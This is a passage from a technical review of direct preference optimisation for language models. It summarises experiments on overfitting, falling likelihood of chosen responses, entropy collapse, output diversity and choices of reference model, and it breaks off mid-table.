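$$\gamma\,\max\big(0,\ \|g(y_l)\|-\|g(y_w)\|\big).$$

If the chosen response's gradient is at least as long as the rejected one's, the inner product of the two cannot exceed $\|g(y_w)\|^2$, so a small step on that pair cannot lower the chosen response's probability. The penalty encourages this condition but does not enforce it, and updates on other pairs can still lower that probability. Jian and colleagues report better results than DPO on reasoning and summarisation. Their method needs more computation because training has to differentiate gradient lengths.

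### Anchoring the chosen response

Other remedies act on the chosen response directly. DPO-Positive, one of the losses that Razin and colleagues analyse, gives extra weight to the chosen log ratio whenever it is negative, that is, whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference. The margin becomes

$$m=\beta\big[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-\rho_\theta(y_w))\big].$$

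With $\beta=0.1$, ordinary DPO gives a loss of 0.26 whether the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses are +2 and −10 or −4 and −16. DPO-Positive with $\lambda=5$ leaves the first loss unchanged but raises the second to 1.17, because it penalises the chosen response's negative log ratio, which lowers the margin to −0.8. Training then pushes strongly to raise the chosen response's probability back towards its reference level.

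DPO-Positive protects the chosen response only up to its probability under the reference model. Once the response is back at that level, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss, and the rejected response can continue towards zero while unrelated responses lose probability. DPO-Positive penalises a model for moving probability from the chosen wording to an equally good paraphrase as much as for moving it to a harmful reply. The team would also have to choose $\lambda$.

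The alternative is to add a likelihood term at all times:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) used this loss for reasoning problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the log-probability of chosen solutions fell under plain DPO but not with the added term. Over several rounds of training, the accuracy of Llama-2-70b-chat rose from 55.6% to 81.6%, although that gain reflects the whole procedure and not just the extra term. The term is still in use: *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) adopted the same loss and found that it outperformed DPO in its setting.

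Adding the likelihood term increases the risk of memorisation. On its own, the term is lowest when the model always gives the training response, which means zero entropy on that prompt. DPO's coefficient on the chosen gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but the likelihood term's coefficient stays constant. With $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and a response of 100 tokens, DPO's coefficient starts at 0.05, five times the likelihood term's 0.01. At a margin of 4.6 it is only 0.001, a tenth of the likelihood term's. By then, a team making many passes over a few thousand pairs would mostly be fine-tuning on its chosen responses. The best $\alpha$ also varies between models, and in the refusal experiments it was ten times larger for Gemma than for Llama.

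### What training logs leave out

Most DPO software logs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A fall in the chosen log-probability gives little information about the text a user will see. A response with a log-probability of −80 has a probability of about $2\times10^{-35}$, so even if it became impossible, the probability released would be far too small to notice. The effect on what users see depends on how token probabilities change after text that the model itself would write, but the logged values are computed on text from the training set.

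The same curve can also accompany very different changes in entropy. Suppose a model answers a prompt in 100 equally likely ways, which gives an entropy of 4.61, and training cuts the chosen answer's probability from 1% to 0.1%. If the other 99 answers split the lost probability equally, entropy barely changes, to 4.60. If one other answer rises to 90% and the remaining 98 split the rest equally, entropy falls to 0.78. The chosen answer's log-probability drops by 2.3 in both cases.

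The log-probability curves also don't reliably indicate quality. In the refusal experiments, filtering increased refusals the most, even though the chosen responses became much less likely. The likelihood term made the chosen responses more likely but had a smaller benefit. *AIPO* (2024) describes a DPO variant whose performance improved even as the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell.

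Ren and Sutherland's sum over top tokens comes closer to measuring entropy, because it shows the model becoming more certain at each position. But it is also computed on the wording of the chosen responses, and a model generating its own text soon diverges from that wording. To find out whether its model has collapsed, the team would have to sample several replies to each new prompt and compare them.

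## Experiments that test overfitting in language models

The original DPO paper left open whether a slight dip in quality late in training was over-optimisation. A year later, two of its authors returned to the question with other colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024). They varied $\beta$, model size, the loss and the amount of training, and measured output quality each time.

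### A decline within the first pass

The experiments used 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and three Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, each model was trained for a single pass over the pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. SLiC uses the loss $\max(0, 1-m)$, which is zero once the margin $m$ reaches 1. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

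With all three losses, win rates rose as models moved away from the reference, then fell once the KL divergence passed a certain point. At small $\beta$, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of the pass, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model moved much further from the reference at the same settings and got worse almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

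A quarter of the pass is 23,000 pairs, or about 180 updates at the batch size of 128. The learning rate was rising for the first 150 updates. No model had seen any pair twice by then, so repetition can't explain the decline, and it can still occur when a team stops training after one pass.

A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop between two checkpoints of one run would be weak evidence. The pattern's recurrence across losses and model sizes is stronger evidence. The pattern also appeared when Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic-HH dialogues with DPO and SLiC.

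SLiC stops widening the margin between a pair of responses once it reaches 1, yet its models declined much as DPO's did. The proof that $\beta$ fails to regularise the model when labels are unanimous depends on margins that grow without limit, so it cannot fully explain the decline. IPO reduces the margin when it exceeds its target, which may be why it kept models closer to the reference model.

For DPO and SLiC, the held-out accuracy of the implicit rewards and the loss both had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, which disappeared among models of the same size.

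A falling log-probability for the chosen responses was no warning either, at least at first. Teams usually fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses, so these resemble samples from the reference. Their average log ratio is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

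which is never positive and becomes negative as soon as the model moves at all. In the experiments, win rates first rose as this average fell, and dropped only after it had fallen a long way.

Rafailov and colleagues described the rise and fall in quality with a formula from earlier work on RLHF. It models quality as $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero when $d$ is $e$ times larger, at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the shape of the decline remains uncertain.

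Summary length accounts for some of the decline. Length explained more of a summary's implicit reward in smaller models and in models trained with a tighter divergence penalty. Correcting for length changed the balance between win rate and divergence but did not stop the decline.

The same paper includes a test with a single preference pair. A small recurrent network, which chose one of three actions at each step of a short sequence, learned from three demonstrations and then from the one pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all put a large share of the probability on a few sequences that were not in the data. The trend was similar at $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs differed considerably, as one would expect if many different models fit one pair equally well.

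### Perfect training accuracy and rising scores

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from an older paper, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 200,000 dialogues and then ran DPO at $\beta=0.1$ on UltraFeedback, with one pair for each of 64,000 prompts. After one pass the model ranked the training pairs perfectly, which they describe as strong overfitting, but further passes still improved its scores.

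| Training | MT-Bench, out of 10 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| One pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Three passes of DPO (the released model) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of about 1 point, so the gain between one pass and three is unlikely to be noise. However, longer DPO training made the model worse when supervised fine-tuning had run for more than one pass. This fits Ren and Sutherland's later finding that log-probabilities fall faster under DPO after longer fine-tuning.

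GPT-4 rated the responses used in the training pairs and also judged both benchmarks. If the model had learned to match GPT-4's ratings at the expense of human preferences, its scores would have gone up. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours models distilled from it when used as a judge. Neither benchmark measures whether a model gives varied answers to the same prompt.

Even so, the result is compatible with the decline on Reddit summaries. Perfect training accuracy requires only small positive margins, which at $\beta=0.1$ need not take the model far from its reference, whereas the early declines came at small $\beta$. Three passes may also have been too few to reach the peak win rate, since Barla and colleagues saw win rates fall only after the first few passes. Zephyr is good evidence that a team needn't stop training just because the model has fitted every pair.

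### Weakening or removing the reference

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied $\beta$ while applying Zephyr's recipe to the same fine-tuned Mistral model and to Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss instead of the last one. The scores below are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. Reward accuracy is the usual held-out accuracy, and likelihood accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability.

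| β | Mistral score | Mistral reward accuracy | Mistral likelihood accuracy | Tulu score | Tulu reward accuracy | Tulu likelihood accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | – | 43.5% | 8.5 | – | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.4 | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 10.0 | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.5 | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.9 | 75.8% | 60.5% |
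| 0.005 | 12.4 | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The best values of $\beta$, 0.01 and 0.02, are well below the 0.1 that Zephyr used, but they are close to values that harm the model. Halving $\beta$ from its best value lowered Mistral's score by almost 4 points and left Tulu below its starting score. Halving it again made Tulu's output degenerate. Yet the degenerate model still ranked 75% of held-out pairs correctly, only slightly fewer than at $\beta=0.1$, so the standard test for overfitting showed little sign of the problem.

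The choice of checkpoint mattered less. Zephyr's released model, taken from the end of training, scored 13.4 on this benchmark, while a run at the same $\beta$ scored 14.0 with a checkpoint chosen by validation loss. For Tulu the figures were 9.2 and 9.4. These models come from separate training runs, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Tunstall and colleagues' view that the extra passes did little harm at that setting.

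Liu and colleagues found that a weaker penalty produced extreme changes in the probabilities of a small part of the vocabulary. A log-probability difference of −10 makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Among frequent tokens, the marker that ends a response had the largest drop in probability, and outputs grew longer as $\beta$ fell. DPO's penalty applies to the whole response, so it can allow a very large change at one token.

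Liu and colleagues also removed the reference, using $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as the implicit reward. This is DPO with a uniform reference, and the matching objective is average reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy. The best version scored 12.8, against 16.3 for DPO, and wrote answers about twice as long. It needed a $\beta$ of 100, which makes the weight on a pair close to 1 if the chosen response trails by one unit of log-probability and about $e^{-100}$ if it leads by one. Training therefore adjusts each pair until the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one, then almost stops, which limits how far the model moves without a reference. Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the higher entropy prevents degeneration.

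Some losses that don't use a reference model had beaten DPO in earlier comparisons. One of them, ORPO, scored 14.7 on this benchmark, which beat Zephyr but did not beat DPO at its best $\beta$. Part of the apparent disadvantage of the reference term came from a poor choice of $\beta$.

A different reference model can also add information. Mistral reached 20.3 at $\beta=1$ when its reference was a stronger model from the same family. The same reference did not help Tulu. Tulu's best score with it was 7.9, which was below its starting point, and its output degenerated at $\beta=0.1$ and below.

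### Pairs on which the reference holds the model back

At $\beta=0.1$, both models in the table still gave the rejected response the higher probability in about half of the held-out pairs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of underfitting to the reference model. The DPO gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}))$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the trained model, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model.

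When $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$, the model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response, but the weight has already dropped to 0.12. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Their method, HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative, which raises the weight in this example to 0.73. On all other pairs, HyPO is identical to DPO.

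Premature satisfaction depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the reference has a difference of −5 and training has made the two responses equally likely. DPO's weight is then 0.007 at $\beta=1$, 0.38 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.49 at $\beta=0.01$, while HyPO's is 0.5 in every case. At the values developers normally use, the problem is therefore serious only for pairs with a much larger negative difference, which long responses can easily have. This is consistent with the table above, where likelihood accuracy rises as $\beta$ falls.

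Better reference models reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Yuan and colleagues found that even a Llama-3-8B model already trained on preferences favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. HyPO outperformed DPO by a relative average of 41% on general instruction-following benchmarks.

A model is not always wrong to give a better response a lower probability than a worse one, since the better response may, for instance, be longer. Some preference labels are also mistaken, and weak updates are better for those pairs. The benchmark gains suggest that, at least in UltraFeedback, the useful updates outweighed the harmful ones. The result might differ for a small dataset with noisier labels.

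### Lost skills and remembered pairs

A model can improve on prompts like those in its training pairs and get worse at other tasks. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, tested this on Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned one copy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and another on mathematics problems. They then trained each copy on unrelated preferences, making one pass over the HH-RLHF dialogues.

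The paper's own method, MPO, raises the chosen response's share of the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses. It uses no reference model and instead mixes in further training on the original fine-tuning data.

| Test | Before | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

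Jiang and colleagues call the losses overfitting to the preference data, but "forgetting" describes them better, since the experiment did not show that the models had memorised particular pairs. IPO's finite target did not prevent the losses in mathematics. MPO's advantage is hard to interpret because its training continued to include data for the tested skills, while DPO's did not include the same extra data. The effect of DPO also depended on the starting model. When the researchers had fine-tuned on the chosen HH-RLHF responses instead, DPO raised HellaSwag accuracy from 77.3% to 82.0%.

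More direct evidence of memorisation came in 2025. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tried to tell from a finished model which pairs had been in its training data. For each pair they computed

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and took a high value as a sign of membership. They report the chance that a random training pair scores higher than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing.

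On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, this chance was 0.93 for Mistral-7B after training with DPO and 0.52 after training with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. DPO directly adjusts the probabilities of the responses in the pairs, whereas PPO uses the pairs only through the reward model and updates on newly generated text.

The result depends on the task. On film reviews, where the preferred response is the more positive one, DPO's figure for Mistral fell to 0.56. The model had exceeded 90% accuracy after a fifth of a pass through the training data. One simple rule fits all of those pairs, so the model can fit them without learning each one individually. The smallest GPT-2 model still reached 0.77 on the same task.

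Feng and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that smaller datasets are easier to identify, though their argument leaves out the reference penalty. The relevant probability is $1-(1-\frac{1}{n\alpha})^n$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ is a tolerance. It depends only slightly on dataset size. At $\alpha=0.5$ it falls from 0.867 for 100 examples to 0.865 for 3,000.

Memorisation did not make the Stack Exchange model worse in any obvious way. Its average reward rose from −1.95 after fine-tuning to −1.04 after DPO, and the share of distinct two-word sequences in its output stayed at 52%. PPO raised the reward more, to −0.77, but the share fell to 42%. Memorisation does put users' privacy at risk if a team collects pairs from them and releases both the trained model and the reference.

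### Changing the number of pairs or passes

Few experiments change only the number of pairs, and those that do provide little evidence about sets of a few thousand pairs or fewer. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared DPO on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs. The trained models satisfied 80.6%, 80.9% and 80.3% of the constraints in SysBench, a test of how well models follow system instructions. The larger sets came from sampling more responses, so the extra pairs may have added little variety in prompts.

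*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 20% and 100% of its preference pairs at $\beta=0.1$, and found diminishing returns from more data. One set of pairs trained the model to resist persuasion. As the set grew, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers after misleading arguments soon levelled off, but it accepted valid corrections less and less often. Held-out pairs from that set would not have revealed this side effect, because they also favour responses that resist persuasion.

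*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used fewer than 400 pairs to train a small model to write sonnets. It scored the sonnets with chrF, which measures the overlap of character sequences with a reference text.

| Pairs | Prompts | Best score | Best after pass | Gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | Already used in fine-tuning | 41.94 | 2 | 0.19 |
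| 65 | New | 41.74 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 325 | 65, with several rejected versions each | 41.46 | 0 | 0 |

Using five times as many pairs on 65 prompts brought no gain. Gains of 0.2 or 0.3 are too small to mean much, and overlap with a reference text is a poor measure of a sonnet's quality. The experiment is better evidence that DPO achieves little with so few pairs than that it does harm.

With more pairs, several passes can work. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) made six passes over about 11,000 pairs of a 7-billion-parameter model's own responses, and the trained model beat the starting model by 64 to 36. Because the batches were large and the learning rate was low, the repetition was less heavy than it may sound.

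| Study | Pairs | Passes | Updates, roughly | Peak learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 92,000 | 1 | 720 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | At small β, best after about 180 updates |
| Tunstall and colleagues | 64,000 | 3 | 6,000 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | Best after the third pass |
| *Investigating on RLHF methodology* | 11,000 | 6 | 260 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | Better than the starting model |

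A team with 3,000 pairs and batches of 32 would make 94 updates per pass, so it would need about 64 passes to match Zephyr's number of updates. How far a model moves from its reference depends on the number of updates, the learning rate and $\beta$, so a small dataset doesn't by itself push it further. With fewer pairs, each mistaken label has more influence, and the same number of updates repeats each pair more often. No experiment described here separates these effects by holding the number of updates fixed while varying the number of pairs.

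### How far the data justifies moving

In September 2026, a study of explicit reward models asked how the acceptable distance from the starting model should grow with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and that only a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward satisfies

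$$\text{gain}\;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Both limits come from picking the best of many draws. The highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ lies about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and a response that nobody compared is average in expectation. The limit on divergence has the same form, because always giving an answer that originally had probability $1/N$ requires a divergence of $\log N$. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant responses, increasing it further cannot raise the bound and makes the model more likely to exploit errors in the reward model.

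| Comparisons | Useful KL if p = 1 | Largest gain, in units of s | Useful KL if p = 0.01 | Largest gain, in units of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

Increasing the data a hundredfold from the team's 3,000 pairs justifies only 4.6 more units of divergence. The value of $p$, which represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, matters as much as the amount of data. If the comparisons carry over poorly, 3,000 pairs justify less than half as much divergence.

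Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used them to select among or reweight the responses of a fixed language model. The square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward, a better fit than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

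None of these tests used DPO, and the result doesn't translate into a value of $\beta$. The bell-curve estimate for the optimum, $\mathrm{KL}=s^2/(2\beta^2)$, would give $\beta\approx0.24$ for 3,000 pairs with $s=1$ and $p=1$, and about 0.21 for UltraFeedback's 64,000. But Liu and colleagues got their best results on UltraFeedback with $\beta$ at 0.01 and 0.02. When $\beta$ is that small, real training stops far short of the optimum, so the formula overstates how far the model has moved. The team would do better to measure the divergence directly on sampled responses.

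### Better chosen responses

A team with a fixed budget could also improve the pairs it already has. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the rejected ones the same consistently improved the trained model. Changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. Improving both together, with the quality gap between them held constant, also helped.

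Their explanation treats the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt as independent samples from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, the reference model's probabilities cancel and the result is exactly $\pi_w$, so DPO only imitates the chosen responses. At $\beta=0.1$, if a response is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, DPO multiplies its probability by about 1,000 before normalisation. In a small dataset, most chosen responses never appear among the rejected ones, so the ratio is infinite and the problem of unanimous labels returns.

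Pan and colleagues state that DPO doesn't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. This can't hold for real language models, because Ren and Sutherland saw the probability of every kind of response they tracked fall during training.

Rejected responses matter when they are too similar to the chosen ones. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained 84 models on pairs built in different ways. Pairs with a small difference in reward gave poor results, although no model fell below its starting checkpoint. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing responses about two standard deviations above and below the average reward gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best with the worst. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, training on pairs of similar responses damaged the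 model. The team could therefore focus on improving the chosen responses and discard pairs whose two responses are nearly alike, even though that leaves fewer pairs.

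## Experiments that measure entropy and diversity under DPO

Entropy collapse is best known from online reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps generating responses and learning from their scores. Ordinary DPO is offline because it uses preference pairs collected before training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches and several intermediate ones on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

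### Offline and online training compared

The experiments applied the DPO loss to responses written by a copy of the model and varied how often that copy was refreshed. Offline DPO never refreshes it, semi-online DPO does so every 5, 10 or 100 updates, and online DPO does so after every update. The experiments also included GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes each one more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

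For mathematics problems, a program checked the answers, and each pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one. For open-ended requests, a reward model chose the best and worst responses. The table includes two mathematics tests and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests for which GPT-4o judged the responses.

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | Arena-Hard | Token entropy during mathematics training |
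|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 23.7% | 27.8 | – |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 28.8% | 38.2 | No visible collapse |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 31.4% | 43.0 | Collapsed |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 32.9% | 50.4 | Collapsed |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 33.6% | 54.3 | Collapsed |

Offline DPO appeared to keep its entropy, but it gained only 6 points on Math500, compared with 11 for online DPO. Online DPO lost entropy much as GRPO did, so a DPO loss with a reference model doesn't prevent collapse by itself. Entropy fell less on open-ended requests than in mathematics.

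In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model together with the copy that wrote the responses. When they kept the reference fixed in the mathematics runs, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short answers. As the earlier calculation for repeated rounds showed, a reference that keeps changing no longer ties the model to its starting point, so the runs that updated it don't test the protection that a frozen reference gives.

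The flat entropy curve for offline DPO is also weak evidence that the model's entropy was preserved. The researchers averaged next-token entropy over the responses used in training, which for offline DPO came from the starting model. A trained model might be uncertain about each next token in a response it would no longer write, yet nearly certain about each one in its own replies. The researchers acknowledge that their measurement may have missed a loss of entropy under offline DPO.

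Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, measured diversity by sampling from trained versions of the same Llama model. They asked each version 10,000 times for a random persona with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. In the DPO pairs, the chosen response followed the format and the rejected one did not. Their diversity measure was the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid responses, averaged here over the three attributes.

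| Model | Valid responses | Distinct values per valid response | Distinct values in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| Offline DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | about 2,030 |
| Online DPO | 100.0% | 8.5% | about 850 |

Offline DPO may not have reduced variety at all, although the researchers' diversity score suggests that it did. Offline DPO more than doubled the number of valid responses, and a larger sample contains more repeats. The number of distinct values (last column, calculated from the other two) also nearly doubled. Online DPO clearly reduced variety, since it gave fewer distinct values than the starting model in more than twice as many valid responses.

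All valid personas had the same reward, so the optimum of the DPO objective keeps the reference model's proportions among them. The offline result is compatible with this prediction, but the online result is not. Both losses contain a reference term, so something else must explain the difference. One possible cause is feedback, because the pairs an online model learns from become more alike as its replies do. The offline model may also have changed less, because training on this single prompt saturated much faster offline.

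Online DPO has an advantage for a team with little data because it can create new pairs from the same prompts on every pass, provided a reliable reward model can label them. The open-ended runs in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* used only 1,000 prompts, and a full pass took 32 updates.

### Why policy-gradient updates lower entropy

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive the change in entropy from a small policy-gradient step. Let $A(a)$ be the advantage of token $a$, meaning its reward minus the average reward. If an update on one token has no side effects on the others through shared weights, entropy at that position changes in proportion to

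$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,\pi(a)\,(\log\pi(a)+H)\big].$$

Entropy falls when the tokens that earn high rewards are mostly ones the model already favours. Suppose a model gives the right token 90% of the probability and the wrong one 10%, and only the right one earns a reward of 1. The advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, and entropy falls. If the model had given the wrong token 90%, the same kind of update would raise entropy. A well-trained model tends to favour good answers from the start, so entropy usually falls. Online DPO also raises the probability of good samples from the current model and lowers that of bad ones, which probably explains why its entropy fell like GRPO's.

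In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy. Variants that held entropy steady scored higher, so this loss was not necessary for learning. A model trained with GRPO on mathematics also did poorly when training continued on AppWorld, a test of tool use, because it no longer explored enough alternatives. The lower scores of offline DPO are therefore not an unavoidable result of keeping entropy.

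Part of the collapse in such experiments can come from rounding. Training software often stores log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Petrenko and colleagues show that the rounding biases the ratios used in clipped policy-gradient updates, which limits increases in the probability of rare tokens. When they corrected this and trained in a more precise format, one method's entropy rose in a setting where it had collapsed. Differences between published entropy curves may therefore reflect the software as well as the training method.

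### Entropy that rises before it falls

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, offline for one pass over 62,600 UltraFeedback pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC's hinge loss, each at six settings. The hinge loss included a term that discourages the chosen response's probability from falling below its value under the reference model.

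During training, they measured entropy over the ten most likely next tokens. To measure quality, they had a reward model compare each model's replies to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Under DPO and IPO, entropy and quality both rose at first. Entropy later began to fall, often at about the same time as quality. In the runs with the widest gaps between chosen and rejected responses, quality declined after about 1,000 updates, roughly halfway through the pass. As in the experiments on Reddit summaries, the decline began before the models had seen any pair twice.

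Entropy also rose and then fell in the earlier example with three tokens, when repeated pushes made a different token the most likely. Shi and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their models. Tokens from the chosen responses start among the most likely. As their probability falls towards that of the alternatives, the model's replies become more varied. Once the alternatives are more likely, further training concentrates probability on tokens that no judge preferred.

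Variety across prompts kept increasing after the reversal, so the team would miss the warning if it only counted distinct phrases in single replies to many prompts.

The hinge loss produced a different fault. Entropy over the top ten tokens kept rising, but those tokens together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary, and quality suffered. Suppose the chance of drawing a token from outside the top ten rises from 0.1% to 1%. In a reply of 200 tokens, the chance of at least one such token rises from 18% to 87%. It might be a nonsensical word or a word from another language, and the model then has to continue from it. In this case, higher entropy means more noise and not more good answers. (Many applications discard improbable tokens when sampling, which removes part of the problem.)

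Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold, and monitoring the total probability of the top tokens. This would take the team few resources because it needs no judge. But entropy can also fall because a model has become more accurate, so a reversal is better treated as a reason to inspect the replies than as a reason to stop. The peak learning rate was 10 to 20 times Zephyr's, so the turning point may come much later in a run with a lower rate.

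In the same experiments, models that kept the likelihood of chosen responses higher answered factual questions better, even where their open-ended replies were worse. A checkpoint selected for good conversation may therefore not be the best one for recalling facts.

### Replacing the KL divergence

These curves show how entropy changes during training, but they don't isolate the effect of the reference term. One way to do that is to change the penalty and keep the rest of the method. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replace the KL divergence with other members of a family called f-divergences. Write $u(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Their loss, f-DPO, is

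$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u(y_w)) - \beta f'(u(y_l))\big).$$

For ordinary DPO, $f'(u)=\log u+1$, and the 1 cancels. DPO's divergence, the reverse KL, is large when the trained model often generates responses that the reference rarely generates. The forward KL, with $f'(u)=-1/u$, is large when the trained model rarely generates responses that are common under the reference, so it should preserve more variety. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, with $f'(u)=\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$, compares both models with their average.

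The choice of $f'$ determines how much a model's probabilities must change to fit a preference pair. If $\beta=0.1$ and only the rejected response's probability changes, DPO has to make that response about 163,000 times less likely to reach a margin of 1.2, whereas with the forward KL a factor of 13 is enough. Raising only the chosen response's probability could never produce this margin with the forward KL, because it can add at most $\beta$, or 0.1.

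Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much those responses overlap, so a lower value means more variety. The α-divergence lies between the reverse KL (α = 0) and the forward KL (α = 1).

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
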